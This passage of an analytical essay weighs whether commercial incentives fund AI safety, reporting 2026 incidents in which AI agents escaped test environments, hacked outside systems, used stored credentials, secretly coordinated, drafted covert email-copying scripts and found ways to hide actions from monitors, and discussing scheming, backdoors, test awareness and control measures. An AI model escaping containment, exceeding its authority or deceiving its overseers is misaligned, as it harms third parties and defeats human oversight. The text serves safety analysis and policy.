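OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A testing partner had left the internet connected by mistake, although the models' instructions said there was no connection. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds details from the company's October filing for a share sale. Four models reached outside systems, in sessions lasting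 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and accessed an individual's personal data.

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its security tests (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, 2026). Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that this happened in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Meta's agents escaped a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems.

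### Safeguards that customers had and the tests lacked

OpenAI already had defences that would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It was monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, running a model with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

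This is evidence of a safety spillover, because defences built for a commercial product would also have protected strangers. But OpenAI hadn't extended those defences to all of its internal tests, where no customer would notice a failure. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove some of them, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only checks whether agents leave the test.

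Anthropic had a similar gap after a much larger effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The engineers' move began in early April, and most teams had met their targets by early summer, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the response to the break-ins.

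The move shows that a company can spend heavily on safety before there is a public victim. Anthropic acted partly to protect itself, because its newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its own use of agents had outgrown its security systems. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and blocked outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic acknowledges that this work left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the July incidents occurred.

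The company also delayed the initial training of its next flagship model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. This helps safety because a stolen model could reach people who would remove its safeguards. But a company has an obvious reason to protect its most valuable property, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were slower to protect people outside their business.

### What the companies stopped and what they built

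The table shows the main stoppages after the July incidents.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
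| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause on 18 August. Immediately after the attack, the company had also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it reviewed each run before letting it restart. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

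OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems more strongly and extend its monitoring. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to stop the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show it is a false alarm. OpenAI also redirected employees to security, safety and alignment. It described the cost as significant but gave no sum or number of staff, so the investment cannot be compared with its product budget.

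Anthropic built a classifier that detects an agent trying to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to adopt new practices, including confirming that each task can be solved, because agents faced with an impossible task tend to look for a way around it.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. One of the flaws was in Brotli,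 a data compression tool that many websites use, so fixing it also protects people who have nothing to do with OpenAI.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several more weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

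The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI acted because of a test result, rather than waiting for the model to harm someone after release. The July attack may still have influenced the decision by showing what an agent that exceeds its authority can do.

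### The cost of a pause is not a research budget

A pause gives up revenue, or at least postpones it, while an investment pays for research, staff or equipment. The lost revenue can be very large. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Suppose all of that growth depended on new models, and a month's delay in training set the company's whole growth path back by a month. Monthly growth is the cube root of 1.45, or about 1.13, so revenue would be

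1 − (1 ÷ 1.13) ≈ 12%

lower than it would have been without the delay. That is about $2 billion a quarter, more than the $1.85 billion Manifund's list of charitable funders expected for the whole of 2026.

The real loss is probably much smaller, because new customers also buy existing models. But even if the company lost the full $2 billion, none of that money would pay for safety researchers, so adding it to the hidden safety budget would measure the company's loss rather than the safety it gained.

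A pause gives safety work more time. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all its capabilities work had stopped on those days while safety work continued as normal, the company would have done a full year of safety work alongside 340 days of capabilities work, or about 7% more safety work for the same amount of capabilities progress.

The actual gain must have been less than 7%, since a lot of capabilities work continued during the August pause. The September pause also covered internal use of the models that safety researchers rely on as tools. During the August overhaul, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first. This was sensible, because a pause achieves little if it stops safety researchers too. Competitors could also keep training. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing makes clear that the company won't slow frontier development on its own.

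The investments may matter more than the pause in the long run. Monitors keep working after training resumes, and OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, a continuing expense that grows with the company's use of agents. The pause mainly helped by giving engineers time to install such systems without new risks appearing every day.

### Better containment, uncertain motives

Critics can object that more secure test environments don't make a model any less willing to break out. Both companies agreed that the incidents were partly failures of alignment. Anthropic thought its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

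The companies worked on these motives as well as on containment. OpenAI expanded its use of rewards for agents that recognise a broken task and stop safely. It also began building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions.

To study the cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations that drew on the summer's incidents, the model tended to attack simulated outside systems, and it would also give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic credits its earlier work on cheating for part of the difference. In April it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward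 hacking.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access off-limits targets 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and Astra may have detected that it was being tested. The company also described Astra's alignment as the result of several long-running projects, so the July attack doesn't account for all of the improvement.

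Later events suggest that the problem remains. Besides the September escape and the results for GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI disclosed another case in November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might stem from training models to resist prompt injection, but was uncertain. If so, training for a defence that customers want unintentionally made the agent less safe.

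### Why the companies acted

The timing supports the view that harm to another company prompted the response. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and the internet. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, security staff repaired the affected system and restarted the hacking tests. OpenAI paused training only after the agents attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

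Poor communication also contributed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They might have stopped the tests if they had. The outside review couldn't resolve this because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to another Fortune article (2026).

OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking ability under its safety policy. The post announcing the pause gives both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons. The policy requires stronger safeguards at this level, and spending to meet that requirement counts as direct effort rather than a market response to harm.

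The role of political pressure is less clear. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The inquiry came after the August pause, so it can't explain the pause unless OpenAI expected it. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. That investigation may have made the companies more careful throughout, but no public evidence connects it to a particular pause.

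Anthropic says many of its staff and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development.

The companies' planned share sales could encourage or discourage caution. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* says Anthropic was aiming to list in the week of 16 November, at a possible value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, while OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. Investors may prefer a careful company, but Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that analysts could judge Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful model. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

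OpenAI also has a more direct commercial motive. Fortune (2026) reports in its coverage of Astra's launch that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company that sells protection against hackers has a lot to lose if its own agents keep hacking people. This motive fits the hidden-budget claim well, but it applies mainly to security failures.

Most likely, the victims and the publicity made the companies act quickly, while existing policies and safety staff shaped what they did. Both companies already had people who knew how to build monitors and study reward hacking. Without that earlier work, they might have responded to the same pressure by doing little more than repairing the test environment.

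### When a response within weeks is too slow

OpenAI's agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. On 19 July, 54 days later, the company began the investigation that uncovered the attack. The delay was survivable because the agents mostly took data and credentials, which a company can investigate and replace. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so there are many smaller failures to learn from.

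More capable agents could do far more damage in 54 days. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Amodei's September warning that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He put the potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei heads a company with an interest in how others pace their work, but the delay matters even if his forecast isn't exactly right.

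Legal liability gives a company little extra incentive to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. Spending prompted by incidents can still prevent similar break-ins, but it can't undo an irreversible failure. A model that hides its aims until it is powerful enough to act on them may also cause no earlier incident that companies could learn from.

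## Scheming and the alignment of superintelligence

Critics of the hidden-budget claim think competition for customers will do little to prevent the most dangerous failures. They worry especially about scheming models, which pursue their own goals while appearing to comply, and about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If a scheming superintelligence took control, the developer might never be able to release a corrected version.

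### How a scheming model could satisfy its users

A model could come to scheme in this way:

1. During training, the model acquires a goal its developers did not intend, such as getting high scores by any means.
2. It works out that it is in training, and that training will change it if it acts on the goal.
3. It behaves as the developers want. Training rewards the behaviour and leaves the goal alone.
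4. The developers see good test results, release the model and give it more important work.
5. The model acts on its goal once people can no longer stop it.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) call scheming "deceptive alignment" and describe the evidence for it as tentative. Nobody knows how likely it is when a company trains a model in the ordinary way.

Until a scheming model turns against people, its customers get the work they pay for. Suppose an accounting firm uses such a model to check invoices. The model has a reason to check them well, because the firm would otherwise stop using it. RLHF would also reward this model and an honest one equally, since the reward model scores their answers, which are the same.

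More testing also helps less against scheming than against an ordinary fault. A fault that strikes at random once in 10,000 tasks is almost certain to appear in 100,000 tests, but a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it could pass all 100,000. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

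Training may also fail to remove a hidden tendency. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor that produced undesirable output only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF and other standard methods did not reliably remove the backdoor. The researchers had planted it themselves, so the experiment shows that hidden behaviour can survive training, but it does not show that models develop such behaviour on their own.

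### When trial and error stops working

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth accepts that this works well in most fields. He argues that if it also works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, because people can fix the problems they see. He concludes that most of the danger lies in worlds where this method fails, and that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those worlds.

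Trial and error fails when nobody can see the problem or when the first serious failure is irreversible. Training can itself hide problems, as it did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp objects.

Commercial AI development is trial and error on a huge scale, so Wentworth's argument would greatly reduce the value of the hidden budget. Suppose there is an 80% chance that trial and error works for alignment, and that the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 1.6% + 10% = 11.6%. Commercial work that halves the risk in the case where trial and error works lowers the total by only 0.8 percentage points, while research that cuts the risk in the other case from 50% to 40% lowers it by 2 points. These numbers are illustrative, and someone more optimistic about trial and error would get a different answer.

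One objection is that trial and error works better in some fields than others, depending on how quickly and clearly mistakes become apparent. Researchers can also often find a small version of a problem that is safe to test. Even if developers have only one chance to align the first AI capable of taking over, they can learn from earlier experiments on weaker models. In Anthropic's work on reward hacking, for example, researchers studied sabotage in a model too weak to do much harm with it. But that was a deliberate safety experiment that no customer had asked for.

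*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to Wentworth, considers starting with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations resembling its training. Developers might then work carefully towards an AI that accepts correction everywhere. The author takes this possibility seriously but still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

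People who argued about alignment research under the 2026 forum post *PSA* also disagreed about how much past technology had depended on theory. Some pointed out that canning came about 50 years before germ theory and steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. Others answered with general relativity, which Einstein worked out largely from theory. A more useful point was that earlier inventors could recover from mistakes. An explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, but work on explosives continued. Theory matters more when people have to succeed the first time. Without germ theory, someone trying to preserve food might not think of boiling the can on the first attempt.

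Google DeepMind accepts part of Wentworth's argument. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that for harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity, "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding how to reduce the risk. Developers therefore have to prepare before they have clear evidence that a model is able to cause such harms.

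But DeepMind's plan depends on trial and error. Shah and colleagues assume that AI won't make large, sudden jumps in ability as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually. DeepMind could then test its methods on each generation and find mistaken assumptions before they become disastrous. This could work even if progress were very fast, provided each step was small. It would work less well against a model that behaved perfectly in every test. The paper also leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work.

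### Losses larger than the company

A developer that foresees a catastrophe may still have too little financial reason to prevent it. Let p be the probability of a disaster, H the harm it would do and V the value of the company responsible. Then

expected cost to society = p × H

expected cost to the company ≤ p × (the smaller of H and V)

The company can't lose much more than it is worth, so any harm beyond that adds nothing to its financial incentive. The table shows this for a company worth $1 trillion facing a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. All the numbers are illustrative.

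| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected cost to society | Most the company can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Suppose a safeguard costs $3 billion and would remove the risk of the $10 trillion disaster. Society would gain $7 billion on average if the company bought it, but the company's owners would lose at least $2 billion.

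The company may also lose much less than the maximum. Victims have to show that the company caused the harm, and they may not sue if each loses only a little. A fault that costs 100 million people $10 each does $1 billion of damage, but hardly anyone will sue over $10.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Trout had treated this as the main flaw in AI companies' incentives but changed his mind in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could easily pay that much, though many AI start-ups of the time could not. Trout's instinct was that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't act very differently even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

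The leading start-ups are now worth far more, which strengthens Trout's point for a $20 billion disaster. But a $10 trillion disaster would still cost more than any of them is worth. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks and works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the outcome, although he says his employer did not fund the research.

### Competition and the reply about shareholders

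Trout thinks the race for customers does more damage than the cap on losses. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage, so developers have good reason to work on that. Preventing a rare disaster gives no such advantage, because customers can't tell that the disaster would otherwise have happened. Competitors can also copy the results of safety research without paying for it. Shah and colleagues likewise want shared standards, to keep competition from reducing safety.

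The fear of going out of business can make a company more or less careful. Bankruptcy costs the owners all the company's future profits as well as its current assets, so they may take more care than the simple model predicts. However, Trout argues that a start-up that is losing money quickly will worry more about falling behind its competitors than about an unlikely lawsuit, and so will spend less on preventing catastrophes.

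Some people reply that shareholders and employees would also be victims. A company's shares would be worthless if everyone died, and its owners presumably want to live. This gives them a real incentive to prevent such a disaster, whether or not anyone could win a lawsuit.

But shareholders and staff would still bear only a tiny part of the harm. Suppose 100,000 people own or work for a company, each values their own life at $10 million, and its product has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. Their combined expected loss is $1 billion. At the same value per life, the expected loss for all 8 billion people is $80 trillion. A shareholder who wants to live may also see little point in paying for caution if a competitor will build the same thing anyway.

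The people in charge may misjudge the danger. Trout gives the example of an idealistic founder who wrongly believes he has solved alignment and releases a superhuman AI despite warnings. More developers mean more chances for this to happen. If each of five developers independently had a 10% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Shared self-interest has sometimes improved safety. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators realised that one company's carelessness could ruin all of them. They created an institute that inspects plants, and the industry's insurer now uses the institute's findings when setting premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, helped by a government regulator that could revoke licences. AI companies could copy it before they have an accident,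 but the nuclear operators acted only after one. People could learn from Three Mile Island because it was not an existential catastrophe.

### What companies do about scheming anyway

AI companies work on scheming even though few customers ask them to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training models not to scheme. They measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting important information. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting.

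The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from those in training, so the models had not memorised the right behaviour for each test.

The models sometimes recognised the tests, which complicates the result. Their written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be evaluating them, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at noticing tests rather than becoming more honest.

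Part of this work has commercial value, since businesses want training that makes a coding agent less likely to lie about finishing a task. But customers can't tell whether the training also removed a hidden goal or only made the model more cautious. Researchers who were looking for scheming had to find that out, so most of the study counts as direct effort.

DeepMind also prepares for the possibility that its training will fail. Shah and colleagues describe a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider. The developer limits what the model can access and monitors what it does, which can reduce the harm even if the model is scheming.

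Companies have also made broader commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, but a company can act on its own test results even when doing so is very expensive, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The dispute over who works on superintelligence

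*PSA*, which appeared in June 2026, has the full title "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment". Its two authors, who work on AI safety but not on alignment, wrote it after meeting someone who assumed that much of the field was trying to solve this problem. They listed the people they knew to be working on it:

- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a research idea of Paul Christiano's
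- probably Sequent, a new organisation announced the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind, including some of its work on the theory of agents and on AI debate
- scattered people at universities or working independently

The list ended with two question marks. The authors wrote that much of the field instead tests what models can do, assesses risks, studies misalignment, works on policy or develops ways to control models that may be misaligned. They accepted that some production alignment might also help with superintelligence, and did not say people were wrong to choose other work. They later changed the title, which they considered unnecessarily provocative.

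Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and founded ARC, called the post a significant overstatement. He estimated that a few hundred people do what he would call direct alignment work, including those who study how training generalises, examine the inner workings of models, or find ways to supervise AI on tasks that are hard for people to judge. He thought many of the lessons from current models would remain important for more powerful ones.

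He agreed that incremental improvements had received much more investment than methods designed to work at any level of ability. One reason was a growing interest in aligning slightly superhuman systems first and then "building the plane as we fly it". He thought there was a real chance that incremental methods would fail if AI began to improve very rapidly, and that the field underrated more fundamental research. But he considered it a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work doesn't help. His view deserves some weight because ARC does the kind of work the post favoured, so he had little to gain by defending incremental work.

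Other commenters found the list inconsistent. One asked why it included ARC's speculative attempt to understand models but excluded people building on current methods for the same purpose. Another pointed out that debate won't work at every level of ability either, and is only a way of producing rewards for training.

The best defence of the post came from a commenter who tried to reconstruct its reasoning. On this reading, people who want to align today's models will choose whatever works best today, and the easiest methods may work only because the models are weak. The commenter was unsure how far to accept this argument, and added that people inside AI companies probably have relevant private information but also incentives that could distort their judgement.

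Several methods depend on models being weak. RLHF needs people who can recognise a good answer. Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model can't solve the task without writing out its steps, and a test environment contains an agent only if the agent can't find a way out. GPT-6 Astra's less informative reasoning and the escapes of 2026 suggest that the last two conditions are already starting to fail. There is also some evidence for Christiano's view, since the training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers developed on a small model also helped larger ones, although the larger models were far from superintelligent.

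The disagreement is partly about the relevance rate within safety research. Suppose 50 of the roughly 600 technical safety staff in the 2025 tally work directly on superintelligence, and the other 550 are each a tenth as useful to that work. The 550 then contribute as much as 55 direct workers, slightly more than the actual 50. If they are only a hundredth as useful, they contribute as much as five or six. These numbers are guesses, but they show how people who agree on what everyone is doing can still disagree about whether almost nobody is working on the problem.

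### Safety methods that fail together

AI companies can combine several safety methods in the hope that one will work when another fails. Suppose each of ten methods has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, the same as with one method. Even if the failures are mostly independent, a 1% chance of circumstances that defeat every method makes the total risk about 1%, and adding more methods with the same weakness doesn't lower it.

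Dung and Mai therefore compared seven alignment methods to see which conditions might make them fail. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models: RLHF, a close relative that replaces human ratings with an AI's ratings based on written principles, and another that uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

The other four differ more from one another. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to qualities such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the combined result.

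The table shows the cost of each method and its resistance to three of the conditions. "No" means Dung and Mai see a real chance of failure, not that failure is certain.

| Method | Cheap enough for companies? | Holds up if a model learns to deceive early? | Holds up if judging work is as hard as doing it? | Holds up if training generalises in dangerous ways? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | No | No | No |
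| AI feedback | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weaker supervisor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Representation engineering | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Scientist AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | No | Unclear | Yes | No |

RLHF and its two relatives share five of the seven weaknesses in the full comparison. Three are in the table. The fourth is that the techniques may fail if a model becomes too capable for its supervisor. This could happen with RLHF if the model's abilities far exceed those of its human raters, and with the other two if ability jumps suddenly from one generation of models to the next. The fifth is that all three techniques may fail if narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely. In one experiment that Dung and Mai cite, training a model to write insecure code had that effect.

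This is a serious problem for the hidden-budget claim. If companies respond to customer demand by spending more on RLHF and similar methods, they may add several layers of protection that all fail against the same scheming model. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, would produce less capable systems or cost far more to use. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will accept these drawbacks while they fear falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

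Combining debate with representation engineering could work with fewer resources, because each method is effective under some conditions where the other fails. Both still depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

Dung and Mai base the ratings on theoretical analysis rather than experiments and call them highly exploratory. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which they treat as safe from early deception in their table but as possibly vulnerable in their discussion.

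Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls that work outside the model, such as the permission systems that businesses have reason to buy for their agents. These controls can also restrain a scheming model, but they give less protection when its harmful work looks like its assigned work, as when it deliberately puts a flaw in a safety study.

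## Effort recounted by type of failure

Getting an assistant to follow instructions and stopping a model from scheming both count as AI safety, but companies spend far more on the first. A single ratio of capabilities to safety hides that difference. In 2020 Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave ten research areas separate scores out of ten for how much they help existential safety, which he defined as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030.

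Robustness to unfamiliar data fell from 5 to 3 to 1 on Critch's scale of neglect. Agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it makes decisions, fell only from 9 to 8 to 7. Critch called all the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (finding out what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
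| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability for what AI systems do | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

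### What Critch expected industry to pay for

Critch expected companies to take care of robustness because they can't sell a product that fails whenever conditions change. A self-driving car trained on dry roads has to cope with rain, or at least notice it and pull over. In a Future of Life Institute interview that same year, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said there was no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would ignore the problem.

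Preference learning had long been crucial to advertising, and he thought companies would keep paying for it. He scored it only 1 for helpfulness, partly because better alignment brings powerful systems into use sooner and leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about them. He expected demand for multi-agent work from companies that want fleets of machines to interact quickly, and those fleets might endanger people.

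In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch predicted that the remaining problems would be both hard and unprofitable. His main example was getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. He compared this to a patient who gets a huge medical bill because the doctor, the insurer and the booking office each left the paperwork to somebody else. None of them wanted that outcome, and none was clearly responsible. Similarly, no company is obviously responsible for harm caused by several companies' systems acting together, though each will hear about harm caused by its own product.

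The three areas Critch expected to be least neglected in 2030 also have his three lowest helpfulness scores. This seems to support critics of the hidden-budget claim, since the market would be covering the research that matters least for human survival. However, his helpfulness score seems to take neglect into account already. He told the interviewer that extra robustness research wouldn't do much about existential risk because industry had so many reasons to do it anyway. Multiplying the two columns would therefore mark robustness down twice for the same reason.

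Interpretability, which aims to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people, is an exception to the pattern. Critch gave it 8 for helpfulness, the joint highest score, and expected its neglect score to fall from 6 to 2 within ten years. If he was right, interpretability is the best candidate in his table for a large commercial spillover.

### How the forecasts look in 2026

Preference learning has gone much as Critch expected. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 people work full time on nudging models towards better behaviour by optimising their output. Most are on companies' own training teams, and most of the industry funds the work. The 2025 tally of all technical safety staff is only slightly higher, at 600, though some people may appear in both counts.

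Agent foundations is still tiny. The founder of Dovetail, a research group in the field, commented under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that the group had averaged about two full-time people that year. The review itself estimated that more than 100 people worked on evaluating what models can do. The 2025 edition lists ten outputs for agent foundations and 57 for red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to see how they fail.

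The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also matches research agendas to the problems they might help with. It lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six for the difficulty of keeping an AI willing to accept shutdown or correction. These counts are a rough guide, since Arb's researchers spent about two hours on each entry. Someone from the research company AE Studio also pointed out that three titles in the section on its work appeared to be invented.

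Critch's forecast of zero neglect for multi-agent work is right about capabilities but too optimistic about safety. Anthropic alone now has tens of thousands of agents running at once, so companies have clearly put effort into making agents work together. But *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found no paper specifically about multi-agent safety among 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Arb's 2025 survey lists 24 outputs on aligning multiple AIs, so the topic has since attracted some interest, though not necessarily from companies.

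Critch had anticipated this split. He expected multi-agent research to keep growing but thought it unlikely to become more civic-minded. In July 2026, the agents in OpenAI's hacking test were supposed to work alone but found ways to contact one another.

### Who pays for interpretability

Interpretability includes two kinds of work with different buyers. One produces explanations for the people who use or regulate a system, such as a bank that must tell a customer why it refused a loan. Delaney and colleagues note that many governments were considering rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable in important contexts. Companies selling to banks or hospitals therefore have a reason to pay for explanations.

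An explanation can satisfy a buyer without revealing what the model actually did, as the practitioner working with radiology clinics complained in 2020.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts and reasoning steps that people can follow. AI companies fund a lot of it. It accounted for 19 of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, second only to research on human feedback. Foundations contribute too. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) mentions a joint effort by ten philanthropies that includes improving interpretability. Universities can also take part, because much of this research doesn't need the largest models.

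Company funding doesn't prove that customers want the research. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that interpretability wasn't yet profitable, since no company was advertising for "transparency engineers". He expected that to change once engineers' poor understanding of their own systems delayed the next product. Interpretability now has some practical uses, such as the probes in Anthropic's biological safeguards, though few customers would have asked for those.

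Safety research can also advance capabilities. Guest and colleagues cite a team that wrote that its work on helping models handle longer texts "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability.

Commercial and safety interests probably overlap most in what *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers in this area apply simple tools, such as probes, to specific problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model, which gives companies quick, measurable results. Whether this approach is enough depends on the type of failure. Researchers can use a probe to look for a kind of deception they already have examples of. Finding a goal that nobody has thought of may require a fuller understanding of the model, which customers are not asking for.

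### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that companies largely study long-term questions and leave research on the products they sell mostly to universities.

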